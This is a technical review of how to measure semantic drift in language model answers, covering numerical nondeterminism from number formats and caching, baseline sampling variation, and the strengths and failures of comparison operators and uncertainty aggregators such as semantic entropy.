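The number format affects how much rounding occurs. FP32 uses 23 of its 32 bits for a number's significant digits, while FP16 uses 10 of its 16 bits and BF16 uses 7 of 16. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that the smallest disturbance to the gap between the top two logits was exactly eight times larger in BF16 than in FP16, as expected with three fewer binary digits. In FP32, batching changed no tokens across their 32,640 positions, but FP32 needs about twice the memory and computation of the 16-bit formats.

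In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on test scores by running models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model that writes long chains of reasoning, accuracy on the AIME'24 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points in BF16, 5.74 in FP16 and zero in FP32.

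AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so 9 points is fewer than three problems. On MATH500, a larger set, the same model's standard deviation in BF16 was 1.04 points. Reasoning models still appear to vary more than other models, probably because longer text gives more chances for a near-tie. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which answers more briefly, had a standard deviation of 1.71 points on AIME'24.

Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, changed only the number format. The same model on the same hardware repeated itself exactly within BF16 and within FP16, but the two formats gave different texts for 49% to 100% of prompts, depending on the model and task. Their results also help to show how often a change in the text changes the answer:

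- On school mathematics problems, TinyLlama wrote the same text in both formats 41% of the time and reached the same final number 58% of the time.
- On programming problems, Qwen2.5-3B wrote the same text 26.2% of the time, but the outcome of running its code agreed 97.6% of the time.

TinyLlama solved only about 2% of such mathematics problems in a related run, so most of its final numbers were wrong, and wrong answers can differ from each other. A stronger model would probably repeat the same answer more often. The programming figure may overstate agreement, since two quite different programs count as agreeing if both fail their tests.

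Total scores can hide these changes. On the 100 mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-3B scored 27% in BF16 and 28% in FP16. But it got 9 problems right only in BF16 and 10 only in FP16, so correctness changed on 19% of them. Correctness changed on 2% of the problems for Llama-3.2-3B, which solved 66% when prompted in its usual format.

A server can also produce different answers because of what it has stored. To save time, it often keeps intermediate results for the opening of a prompt and reuses them when a later request starts the same way. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) isolates this effect on 80 tasks in which a model uses software tools over several steps, sending requests one at a time with greedy decoding so that batch size cannot vary. With reuse turned off, every repeat matched token for token. Turning it on changed the course of the tasks 37.4% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B with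 16-bit weights, and 82.5% of the time after compression to four bits.

Stored results could distort a test of semantic drift. If an evaluator sends the original prompt ten times in a row, the later runs can reuse results from the earlier ones. A reworded prompt with a different opening sentence cannot reuse those results, so the server computes its first answer differently. Turning reuse off avoids the problem. If the provider doesn't allow that, alternating the two prompts at least keeps the fresh computations from all falling on one of them.

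A few matching repeats are weak evidence that a system is deterministic. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a prompt that Qwen3-8B answered in five batch settings. The answer in a batch of 8 identical prompts diverged from the others at token 58, while batches of 32 and 128 produced the same text as running the prompt alone.

Text length can also matter. In one of Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's models, batching never changed the gap between the top two logits in 512-token texts. In 384-token texts, it changed the gap at more than half of the positions with batches of 8 and 16, but at none with batches of 32. The lengths at which this happens depend on the software, hardware and model. Still, a perturbation that adds a sentence to the prompt could change the amount of rounding noise in the answer, as well as what the model is responding to.

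### Rounding when answers are sampled

Rounding also changes the probabilities that a sampling decoder draws from. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran prompts 50 times in batches with other questions and recorded how much each token's probability varied. Probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8 varied the most, and those near 0 or 1 hardly varied. The pattern was much the same across the four models and four kinds of processor they used.

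With two candidate tokens, a small change in the logits affects the softmax probabilities most when the tokens are nearly tied. The leading token's probability depends only on the gap between the two logits. Widening that gap by 0.1 raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.525, but raises 0.99 only to 0.991. A disturbance of 0.1 is realistic, since Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured a standard deviation of 0.08 in BF16.

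If one token decided the advice in the symptom example, the same disturbance would raise the probability of "see a doctor today" from 0.70 to about 0.72. Fu and colleagues conclude that rounding could have a substantial effect on sampled text. For a single decision like this one, though, the effect is small compared with that of sampling, which makes two answers to the same prompt disagree 42% of the time. Rounding matters more when an evaluator hopes to detect a shift of only one or two percentage points, particularly if the two prompts ran under different server loads.

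### How often refusals change with the seed

Larsen's study of harmful requests used five seeds at each of four temperatures, for 20 runs in total. The temperature can therefore be held fixed to count how often the label changes when only the seed does. The table gives the percentage of requests whose five responses did not all get the same label.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
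|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | 12.0 | 9.2 | 5.1 |
| 0.3 | 9.9 | 17.6 | 15.4 | 12.7 |
| 0.7 | 11.3 | 18.6 | 20.1 | 17.2 |
| 1 | 12.6 | 18.4 | 22.8 | 23.6 |

At temperature zero, the seed doesn't affect which tokens are chosen, so the changes in that row come from the computation or from the judge model that assigned the labels. Larsen compared the texts for two of the models and found that Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical responses to 73.4% of requests, while Qwen 2.5 7B did so for 17.6%. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the label changed on 81 requests at temperature zero, and for at least 9 of them the judge gave different labels to identical texts.

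### Would deterministic inference solve the measurement problem?

With batch-invariant kernels and greedy decoding, the baseline variation would be zero, so an evaluator could send each prompt once and be sure that any difference between the outputs came from the change to the prompt. But every change in the output's wording would then count as an effect, even if an extra space in the prompt had only switched the model's choice between two almost equally likely tokens. The evaluator would still have to decide whether the meaning had changed.

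Repeating a deterministic run also adds no information, because a thousand copies of one answer are still one draw from the output distribution. The repeats cannot reveal a shift in probability that leaves the greedy answer unchanged.

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly in *Stochastic CHAOS* against deterministic inference as the normal way to run or evaluate models. In their view, a model represents a distribution of possible texts, and a single fixed output hides the model's uncertainty and its rare dangerous answers. They distinguish three goals. Bitwise determinism means that every run gives the same output. Distributional reproducibility means that individual outputs may vary but their frequencies stay the same. Semantic stability means that the meaning stays the same when the prompt is repeated or slightly changed. An evaluator measuring semantic drift between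 two prompts needs distributional reproducibility, because otherwise the output distribution for either prompt could change during the test.

Joshi and colleagues tested 17 models on four tasks from GLUE, an older benchmark of language understanding. They divided each model's accuracy on reworded questions by its accuracy on the originals, so a ratio of 1 meant rewording did not lower accuracy. Claude's ratios were 0.85 to 0.91 with sampling and 0.79 to 0.82 with greedy decoding.

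However, the sampling result was a majority vote over ten answers, while the greedy result was a single answer, so the advantage could come from the voting. The result is good evidence that one answer can understate what a model can do. It is not evidence against deterministic computation, because a deterministic server could produce ten different answers from ten seeds and take the same vote.

Servers can already produce reproducible output without greedy decoding. *CoRun* (2026) tested its method for deterministic serving by sampling at a temperature of 0.6 with a fixed seed. Three models answered 32 prompts, first one at a time and then in a batch of 32. Every token and its probability matched between the two runs, though the answers were at most eight tokens long.

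Joshi and colleagues accept that deterministic modes are essential for debugging, checking that a software update has not changed a system's behaviour, and some kinds of reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers and learns from the rewards they receive. Thinking Machines Lab found that when the generating and training software computed slightly different probabilities, the reward collapsed partway through the run. Making the probabilities match to the last bit prevented the collapse, but so did a standard statistical correction.

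Du and colleagues give auditing as another use. An auditor may fail to reproduce a logged answer only because the second machine uses a different number format. Similarly, if a team studying semantic drift samples a hundred answers to each prompt with recorded seeds on a deterministic server, another team can regenerate the same answers and check how they were scored. Deterministic generation is slower, though. In Thinking Machines Lab's test with a smaller model, it took 42 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers, compared with 26 seconds normally.

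Evaluators of commercial models often have less control over temperature. According to *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), GPT-5 does not let users set it. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, includes reasoning models that do not accept a temperature of zero. It runs them at their default setting and lists their results in the temperature-zero column with an asterisk, so those scores come from sampled answers.

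With such models, the only way to find out how much the answers vary is to repeat the prompt, and an average over many questions can make them look steadier than they are. When researchers ran GPT-5 three times on the same task, writing test cases for 43 software requirements, its overall success rate was close to 96% each time, but the number of valid test cases changed between runs for 10 of the requirements.

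## How is the difference in meaning between two answers scored?

An evaluator who has sampled several answers to each prompt still has to turn them into a measurement. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, divide this work between two components. A comparison operator scores how close two answers are in meaning, and an aggregator combines the scores for all the pairs into one number. If y_i and y_j are two answers to a question x, the operator s fills a table with the entries

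S_ij = s(y_i, y_j | x),

and the aggregator F reduces the table to a result, U = F(S).

U measures uncertainty, so all the answers come from a single prompt, and U is high when they disagree. The same division works for semantic drift. Ten answers to an original prompt and ten to a rewording form 190 pairs. In 100 of these, the two answers come from different prompts. The other 90 pairs each come from a single prompt and provide the baseline variation.

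A weak operator, which scores agreement and disagreement almost the same, can make drift hard to detect with any aggregator. In the symptom example, two answers to the same prompt agree 58% of the time, and answers to different prompts agree 42% of the time. An operator that scores agreement as 1 and disagreement as 0 gives averages of 0.58 and 0.42, which differ by 0.16. One that scores agreement as 0.95 and disagreement as 0.91 gives averages of 0.933 and 0.927. The advice has changed just as much, but the difference is now 0.006, and a slight change in the length or tone of the answers could affect the scores by more than that.

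### Matching strings

Exact match scores two answers as 1 if they are identical and 0 otherwise. It works well when each answer contains a short part that can be compared on its own, such as a final result. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) treats two responses as equivalent if they pick the same option in a multiple-choice question, or if their final answers to a mathematics problem are mathematically equal, regardless of the reasoning that precedes them. Free-text medical advice has no such part, and two answers that both mean "see a doctor today" will almost never have identical wording.

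Word-overlap scores give partial credit when two texts share some of their words. The simplest, Jaccard similarity, is the share of the texts' distinct words that appear in both. BLEU, the translation score, mainly measures the share of the output's short word sequences that appear in the reference. Its counterpart ROUGE, in its original form, measures the share of the reference's sequences that appear in the output.

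When both texts are a model's answers, neither is the reference, and the score depends on which one is treated as the reference. Suppose the reference is "See a doctor today" and the output is "Do not see a doctor today". Counting single words, the BLEU-style score is the share of the output's words that appear in the reference, which is 4/6, or 0.67. The ROUGE-style score is the share of the reference's words that appear in the output, which is 4/4, or 1. Swapping the two texts swaps the scores. Both scores are high although the two answers give opposite advice, whereas "Get medical help this afternoon" gives similar advice to "See a doctor today" but scores zero against it on either measure.

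Overlap responds well to the amount of text that has changed. *SAGE* (2025) inserted extra text into documents and checked whether similarity fell by the expected amount, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Jaccard similarity scored between 0.94 and 0.97, and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large scored between 0.74 and 0.78. However, the test favours Jaccard, because the expected similarity after inserting a proportion p of new text was 1 − p/(1 + p), or 1/(1 + p). This is exactly the Jaccard similarity if the original words are all distinct and the inserted words are all new.

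Counting distinct answers fails in another way, because almost every answer is unique at a temperature of 0.7. Nicholson found this both with and without perturbations. When Nicholson fed each of GPT-4o-mini's answers back to it as the next prompt, the answers became more alike, with mean Jaccard similarity rising from 0.52 to 0.71, but the share of unique answers also rose, to 100%.

At a temperature of 0.7, perturbing the prompts lowered Jaccard similarity from 0.52 to 0.44 for GPT-4o-mini and from 0.47 to 0.40 for Llama 3.1 8B. At temperature zero, it fell from 0.89 to 0.63 and from 0.97 to 0.79, respectively. The study is small, and it uses only lexical measures, so these falls could come from new phrasing, new content or both. Nicholson describes lexical measures as a conservative lower bound on drift but also warns that they count harmless paraphrases as drift, which means they can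 overstate changes in meaning and so are not a lower bound on them.

### Comparing embeddings

A sentence encoder is a neural network that turns a text into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that can be treated as a direction in space. Ideally, texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two embeddings u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|).

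The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96.

Embedding similarity can account for synonyms, which string measures cannot, but it often stays high after a small edit that reverses the meaning. Hoche and colleagues took 1,000 correct answers and had a language model change only the key fact in each, for example by naming Alfred Wallace instead of Charles Darwin as the author of *The Origin of Species*. The mean cosine similarity between the original and contradictory answers was 0.91. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.98 between a long sentence about research grants and the same sentence with "not" added. Two affirmative versions of the sentence that differed by two words scored lower, at 0.96.

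Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, traces the problem to how people write. Reversing an instruction usually means changing a word or two, while restating it replaces nearly all the words. In Frias's texts, natural reversals had a Jaccard similarity of about 0.72 with the original, and full restatements had about 0.06. An encoder that responds strongly to wording will therefore tend to score the reversal as closer to the original than the restatement.

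Frias audited an operational safety check that was meant to flag a rewritten instruction whose meaning had changed, using a cosine similarity below 0.60 as the trigger. It flagged none of 56 edits that changed the meaning, and the lowest score among them was 0.83. Changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" scored 0.96. A higher threshold would not have helped much, because faithful rewrites scored between 0.87 and 0.99, in the same range as these edits.

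But embeddings do contain some information about such reversals. Frias also built pairs in which reversals and paraphrases overlapped equally with the original, and used AUROC to measure how well each encoder separated them. AUROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen paraphrase scores higher than a randomly chosen reversal, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The two strongest encoder set-ups reached 0.79 to 0.90, though the audit had only ten pairs for each combination of meaning and overlap. The best threshold for an encoder also differed by 0.11 to 0.56 between texts with high and low overlap, so an evaluator could not set one threshold for both.

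Some methods take the embedding from inside the model that wrote the answer. Hoche and colleagues tested this on 491 pairs in which a correct and an incorrect answer ended with the same four words, such as "Heath Ledger played the role in the film" and "Jack Nicholson played the role in the film". The mean similarity between the two answers' internal representations at the last token was 0.87, even though their meanings differed. The same error could occur when a model gives two different recommendations but closes both answers with a stock line about seeking help if symptoms worsen.

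Text length also affects the score. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, cut the same 20,000 Reddit comments to different lengths and measured the mean similarity between different comments. Increasing the length from 10 words to 150 raised the mean from 0.904 to 0.968 with the encoder DeBERTa and from 0.452 to 0.612 with BGE. With a third encoder, mpnet, it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151. The same cosine similarity can therefore mean different things with different encoders, since DeBERTa gives unrelated comments a score that would indicate near-identical texts with mpnet.

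Text length can distort similarity scores, as it did in an earlier study by Liu. That study found that conservatives' comments on one forum had become more alike after late 2022, relative to liberals' comments on another. When Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, they still found 81% of the difference. In a drift test, a perturbation that makes a model write longer answers could likewise make the answers look more alike even as their content diverges. To avoid this, Liu and Shu compare texts within bands of similar length.

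### Checking entailment in both directions

A natural language inference (NLI) model takes two texts and estimates the probability that the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Two answers should mean the same thing if each entails the other. Hoche and colleagues write the resulting operator as

S_ij = 1 if (x and y_i entail y_j) and (x and y_j entail y_i), and 0 otherwise.

The question x is included because a short answer such as "Paris" is not a complete claim without it. Many methods use this operator to group sampled answers by meaning.

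Other methods use the probabilities themselves, and the choice of formula can change the score a great deal. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) compares three formulas: p_e, 1 − p_c and p_e / (p_e + p_c), where p_e is the probability of entailment and p_c the probability of contradiction. If an NLI model gives a pair of answers 0.20 for entailment, 0.05 for contradiction and 0.75 for neither, the three scores are 0.20, 0.95 and 0.80. "See a doctor today" and "Drink plenty of water" do not contradict each other, so 1 − p_c would miss a change from one piece of advice to the other.

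Two-way entailment has the opposite weakness, because it fails when one answer adds a detail. Hoche and colleagues paired the shortest correct answer to each of 1,000 questions with the longest. In one pair, the short answer was "Charles Darwin." and the long one was a sentence that also gave the year of publication. The mean entailment probability over both directions was only 0.29. They attribute this to entailment being one-way, since the short answer does not imply the extra detail. But if the model had reliably recognized that the long answers entail the short ones, the mean would have been at least about 0.5, so it must also have missed many entailments that do hold. Bare names seem to be part of the cause, since the score was 0.27 when they compared full sentences with reference answers that were usually a single name.

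These pairs are equivalent only as answers to the question, since the longer answer also gives the book's publication year, 1859. Someone checking whether a model still names the right author can ignore that detail, but someone checking whether a rewording removes warnings from medical advice needs an operator that detects missing details.

NLI models can also fail on unfamiliar text. On one of Frias's small collections, an NLI model separated harmful edits from faithful rewrites with an AUROC of 0.83. On a second, separately written collection, it scored 0.53, barely better than chance.

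### Asking another language model

An evaluator can put two answers into a prompt, usually with the question, and ask a judge model whether they are equivalent. In *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025), the judge had to reply "yes" if two long answers gave "the same core information" about the question and "no" otherwise. The word "core" leaves the judge to decide which details matter.

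Language-model judges can compare meaning well when the texts are short and the criterion is narrow. *TACT-Bench* (2026) used GPT-4.1 to decide whether pairs of free-text database entries, such as two descriptions of damaged goods, recorded the same facts. The model agreed with human annotators 91% of the time on 100 pairs. *Peerify* (2026) used GPT-5-mini to compare claims taken from peer reviews, and the model agreed with a human on 89% of 150 pairs. Agreement was lowest for a set in which many claims were long.

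An error rate of this size makes a measurement of drift less sensitive but still usable. If a judge is wrong on 9% of pairs, equally often for matching and differing answers, the rates of disagreement in the symptom example change from 42% and 58% to about 43% and 57%, and the gap shrinks from 16 points to about 13. Errors distort the measurement more if they depend on the prompt, for example because the rewording produces longer answers that the judge finds harder to compare.

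The score also depends on whether the judge sees the two answers together. Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *One Token Away from Collapse*, added trivial instructions to prompts, such as a ban on commas, and found that models wrote much less thorough answers. When a judge rated each answer separately, it recorded only a 3.5% fall in quality. When the same judge saw the answers to the original and altered prompts side by side, it recorded a 23% fall in how thoroughly they covered the topic. Separate ratings can miss changes because two different answers may both earn an 8 out of 10. Side-by-side ratings may also exaggerate a contrast, and the human check doesn't rule this out, because the raters saw pairs too.

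A judge is itself a language model with a prompt, so its verdicts can change when someone rewords its instructions. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, measured this with 25 judges and 880 items. Each judge received an item under one wording, then again under the same wording, and did the same with a second wording. One pair of instructions asked whether a statement was "factually correct" and whether it was "accurate". The cost of rewording is

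ΔJSS = JSS_para − JSS_rep,

where JSS_para is the share of items that get the same verdict under both wordings, and JSS_rep is the share that get the same verdict when the wording is repeated. Claude Haiku gave the same factuality verdict on every repeat but on only 95.6% of items after rewording, a cost of 4.4 percentage points.

The table gives the average cost for each task, leaving out results where a judge agreed with itself on less than 90% of repeats.

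| Task | Agreement lost to rewording (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | 18.1 |
| Deciding whether a statement is correct | 5.7 |
| Choosing the better of two responses | 4.5 |
| Choosing the more relevant of two passages | 3.4 |

Judges from the same company tend to share weaknesses. After Bellibatlu and colleagues accounted for this, only the losses for coherence and correctness were clearly above 2 points, the threshold they had set for a practically meaningful loss. Much of the loss for coherence came from the five-point scale, and it fell to 7.4 points when they merged the ratings into "high" and "low".

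Of these tasks, the yes/no task of checking a statement is probably the closest to deciding whether two answers are equivalent. It suggests a loss of several points, though the loss could be larger for an instruction as open to interpretation as "the same core information". An evaluator who uses one instruction for every pair can still fairly compare pairs of answers to the same prompt with pairs of answers to different prompts. Comparing drift scores from two studies is riskier if their judges had different instructions.

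Running the judge at temperature zero doesn't stop its verdicts from depending on wording. Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, found that lowering a Qwen judge's temperature from 1 to 0 removed almost all the variation between repeated calls but raised the variation due to wording nearly fivefold. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so a small shift in the probabilities can reverse a nearly tied verdict.

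### Training an encoder to compare answers

Hoche and colleagues argue that the ready-made operators are all limited because they were built for other purposes, and they trained one for this task. Their encoder takes the question and one answer together and produces a unit-length embedding. The score for two answers is the cosine similarity of their embeddings.

To get training data, they asked Llama-3.1-8B each of 3,160 factual questions ten times. A judge model marked every answer as correct or incorrect against a reference. They assumed that all correct answers to a question mean the same thing and that a correct answer never means the same as an incorrect one. From each question with at least two correct answers and one incorrect answer, they drew a triplet: a correct answer a, another correct answer p and an incorrect answer n. The training loss for a triplet is

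max(0, s(a, n) − s(a, p) + 0.2).

If the two correct answers score 0.90 as a pair and the correct and incorrect answers score 0.80, the loss is 0.10. The loss reaches zero once the correct pair scores at least 0.2 higher than the mixed pair. The incorrect answer often has the same topic and wording as the correct one, so the encoder has to learn from the words that state the fact.

The trained encoder did better on all of their diagnostic pairs.

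| Pairs of answers | Desired score | Ready-made operator | Trained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same wording, different key fact | Low | 0.91 (sentence encoder) | 0.45 |
| Different answers, same ending | Low | 0.87 (internal representations) | 0.35 |
| Shortest and longest correct answers | High | 0.29 (NLI model) | 0.80 |
| Full sentence and reference answer | High | 0.27 (NLI model) | 0.57 |

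These tests favor the trained encoder, because the pairs come from the same dataset and generation process as its training data, though from a different part of the dataset. Hoche and colleagues put two answers in the same meaning cluster if they score above 0.5. Pairs with altered facts had a mean score of 0.45, so many contradictory pairs could still be clustered together by mistake.

In the main experiment, which used other models and datasets, Hoche and colleagues substituted their encoder into seven measures of uncertainty and tested each on 18 combinations of model and dataset. Performance improved in 120 of the 126 settings. The best version had a mean AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the best existing measure. The encoder was also faster because it processes each answer only once. With 20 answers, an NLI model has to run 380 times to check all 190 pairs in both directions.

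Most of the gain came from the training. An encoder trained the same way but without the question reached 0.742, compared with 0.759 with the question. Replacing the incorrect answers in the triplets with answers to unrelated questions lowered the result more, to 0.705.

AUROC in this experiment is the probability that a question the model got wrong receives a higher uncertainty score than one it got right. It therefore measures how well the score predicts errors, which is a different task from measuring drift. If a model always says that the capital of France is Madrid, a good operator will put all its answers in one cluster. The wrong answer will then have low uncertainty, which lowers the AUROC even though the operator made no mistake.

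A drift test must also detect a change from one wrong answer to another, such as from Madrid to Lyon. The training triplets never compare two wrong answers. Hoche and colleagues show that the encoder scores two phrasings of the same wrong answer at 0.98, but separating two different wrong answers is harder. A question about a symptom may have no single correct answer to train on.

When two answers come from different prompts, the evaluator must also choose which question to give the encoder with each answer. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) embedded original and paraphrased questions, each joined to its own answer, and found larger distances when the paraphrase had made the answer wrong. This is encouraging, but part of each distance comes from the difference between the questions, so even identical answers would be some distance apart. Pairing every answer with the original question would avoid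 this, as long as the paraphrase has the same meaning.

### One changed claim among twenty

If two answers each made the same twenty claims and their similarity were the average over those claims, reversing one claim would only lower the score from 1 to 0.95. Embedding similarity can fall even less. *Focus On Facts* (Adeola, 2026) altered one fact in each of a set of passages averaging 116 words. The altered copies had a mean cosine similarity of 0.99 with the originals, while faithful but much wordier rewrites had 0.83. The encoder scored the altered copy as closer to the original than the rewrite in 99.58% of 8,327 cases.

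Adeola then trained the encoder to score faithful rewrites higher than altered copies, much as Hoche and colleagues trained theirs. It still scored the altered copy higher in about 70% of cases. It also became worse at identifying short summaries as faithful to their source, because it had learned to treat omissions as differences.

An alternative is to split a long answer into claims and check them separately. *Trust Before Fusion* (2026) does this when checking facts, because a score for the whole answer can mask an error in a date or a name. Bouchard and colleagues describe the usual procedure. A language model breaks an answer into short statements that each make one claim. An NLI model then estimates how strongly each of m other answers entails each claim, and the score for a claim c is the average

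(1/m) Σ_j p_e(y_j, c).

The one-way nature of entailment is an advantage here, since the other answer should contain the claim but may contain much else.

This simple method performed about as well as more elaborate ones. Bouchard and colleagues tested it on biographies and scientific facts from five models, again by how well low scores predicted false claims. It had the best AUROC in three of ten combinations of model and dataset and was within 0.01 of the best in the others. It also needs far fewer checks than comparing claims with claims. An answer had about 25 claims, so comparing them with ten other answers took 250 checks. Splitting those ten answers into claims too, and comparing each with the original 25, would have taken 6,250.

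To measure drift, an evaluator could score each claim twice, once against other answers to the original prompt and once against answers to the perturbed prompt. In the symptom example, a perfect NLI model would detect "see a doctor today" in 70% of the answers to the original and 30% of the answers to the rewording. Comparing the two scores shows which advice changed, with the first score as the baseline.

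In their study of trivial instructions, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract 11 to 20 claims from each ordinary answer and check whether each claim also appeared, allowing for paraphrase, in the answer to the altered prompt. On average, 49.8% of the claims did. When the instruction banned bullet points, the answers kept 89% of their length but only 58% of their claims, so shortening alone could not explain the loss.

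Some claims would also disappear if the model answered the same prompt again, as some clinical concepts did when Pu and colleagues repeated patients' questions. The 49.8% measures how much the two sets of answers differ, but without a similar baseline for claims, it is unclear how much of that difference the instruction caused.

Checking only the original answer's claims also misses anything the new answer adds, such as "but there is no need to hurry". Checking the new answer's claims against the original as well would catch these additions. A claim counts as lost whether the new answer omits it or contradicts it, although a contradiction is usually more serious. An NLI model can distinguish the two because it gives contradiction its own probability.

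The claim scores must then be combined into one score for the pair of answers. Averaging them brings back the original problem, since one reversal among twenty claims again gives 0.95. Taking the lowest score catches the reversal, but it also makes the result sensitive to a single scoring error. If the model wrongly rejects 5% of preserved claims, it will reject at least one of twenty 64% of the time. In Bouchard and colleagues' tests, using the minimum made scores for whole answers worse at predicting factual accuracy, though they suggest it for high-risk uses where missing one bad claim could have serious consequences.

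Splitting an answer into claims also removes the connections between them. "See a doctor today if the pain spreads" can turn into "see a doctor today", which is different advice. Splitting also discards the order of the claims. Rearranging the reply to the dizzy user in *CARE-Bench* would keep every claim, so the comparison would show no change, even though the user might act differently.

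## How are many sampled answers combined into one measure?

After an evaluator scores the pairs of answers, the aggregator combines the scores into a single number. That number can measure spread, which is how much the answers to one prompt differ in meaning, or distance, which is how far the meanings shift from one prompt to another. Semantic drift is a distance, but most published aggregators measure spread because researchers built them to estimate a model's uncertainty.

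Pooling answers across wordings makes it hard to tell whether disagreement comes from the rewording or from random sampling. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a common procedure that paraphrases a question several times, collects answers to all the versions, and computes one uncertainty score from them. In the symptom example, with equal numbers of answers to each wording, half of the pooled answers would mean A and half B, so two random answers from the pool would disagree 50% of the time. A model evenly split between A and B under both wordings would give the same figure, even though the rewording had no effect on it.

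### The spread of meanings under one prompt

The simplest measure of spread is the average similarity over all pairs of answers. In *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026), DeepSeek answered the same 44 questions about a scientific paper eight times, and the cosine similarity between runs averaged 0.664. Similarity was 0.921 when the question asked for a plain fact such as the publication reference, and 0.750 when it asked what data the paper's researchers had used. Both figures are above the average, so the answers to more open-ended questions must have varied a good deal more.

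If the comparison operator gives only 1 or 0, the average is the share of pairs that agree. When n answers fall into clusters of sizes n_1, n_2 and so on, that share is

Σ_k n_k (n_k − 1) / (n (n − 1)).

*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) uses the share of pairs of attempts that agree to check whether a model translates an engineering requirement into the same logical formula each time. If four of five attempts match, six of the ten pairs agree and the score is 0.6.

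Counting the clusters is even simpler, but it ignores their sizes. The count is two whether ten answers split nine to one or five to five.

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) introduced in *Semantic Uncertainty*, takes the sizes into account. The evaluator first samples several answers to a question. An entailment model then compares each answer with one member of every cluster formed so far. If each of the two entails the other, given the question, the new answer joins that cluster, and if it matches none of them, it starts its own. Next, the evaluator adds up the probabilities of the texts in each cluster c to get a probability p(c) for each meaning. The semantic entropy is

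SE = − Σ_c p(c) log p(c).

The entropy over meanings is zero when all the answers mean the same thing. For k meanings, it reaches its maximum, log k, when they are equally likely. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a model naming the capital of France. If it answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, the three texts have three meanings and the entropy is 0.94. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead, the entropy of the texts is still 0.94, but the first two answers form one cluster with a combined probability of 0.9, so the semantic entropy is 0.33.

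Comparing a new answer with only one member of a cluster saves time, and it is safe if two answers that each mean the same as a third also mean the same as each other. But entailment models make mistakes, so the clusters can depend on the order of the answers. They can also depend on how detailed the answers are. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers gave only the year, 1998, and others gave 1 October 1998. The method put them in separate clusters and treated the model as uncertain, although the answers were compatible.

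Farquhar and colleagues also use a version that needs no token probabilities. It sets p(c) to the share of sampled answers in the cluster, so seven answers out of ten give 0.7. They needed this version for GPT-4, whose token probabilities were not available at the time, and found that it worked about as well as the original on models where they could run both.

Semantic entropy is designed to detect likely errors, particularly confabulations, which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, when asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the right mutation and sometimes a neighbouring one. Across 30 combinations of model and task, with ten answers per question, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for the entropy of the texts themselves. Semantic entropy is zero when a model repeats the same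 error every time, so it misses such errors.

None of this tests whether semantic entropy can detect a change between prompts, and the measure isn't suited to that task. If a model always gave A under the original prompt and always gave B under the rewording, its semantic entropy would be zero both times.

### Allowing for near-misses

Semantic entropy ignores how similar the clusters are to each other. "See a doctor today, or tomorrow if there are no appointments" may end up in a different cluster from "See a doctor today", and semantic entropy then treats the two as no closer in meaning than "See a doctor today" and "Wait a few days".

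Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, replace the clusters with a table of graded similarities. An entailment model compares every pair of answers in both directions, and each direction adds 1 to the link between them for entailment, 0.5 for a neutral verdict and nothing for a contradiction. A formula borrowed from the physics of heat then spreads similarity along the links, so that two answers with many close neighbours in common also count as close. Finally, they scale the table so that its diagonal adds up to one, and compute

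KLE = − Σ_i λ_i log λ_i,

where the λ_i are the eigenvalues of the table. Under this scaling the eigenvalues are never negative and add up to one, so they can stand in for the probabilities of meanings.

For two answers with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. If the answers have nothing in common, s is 0 and the measure is 0.69, the same as the semantic entropy of two equally likely meanings. If s is 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1 and the measure falls to 0.33, and if s is 1, the measure is 0. Nikitin and colleagues prove that for any clustering there is a similarity table that gives exactly the semantic entropy, so semantic entropy is a special case of their measure.

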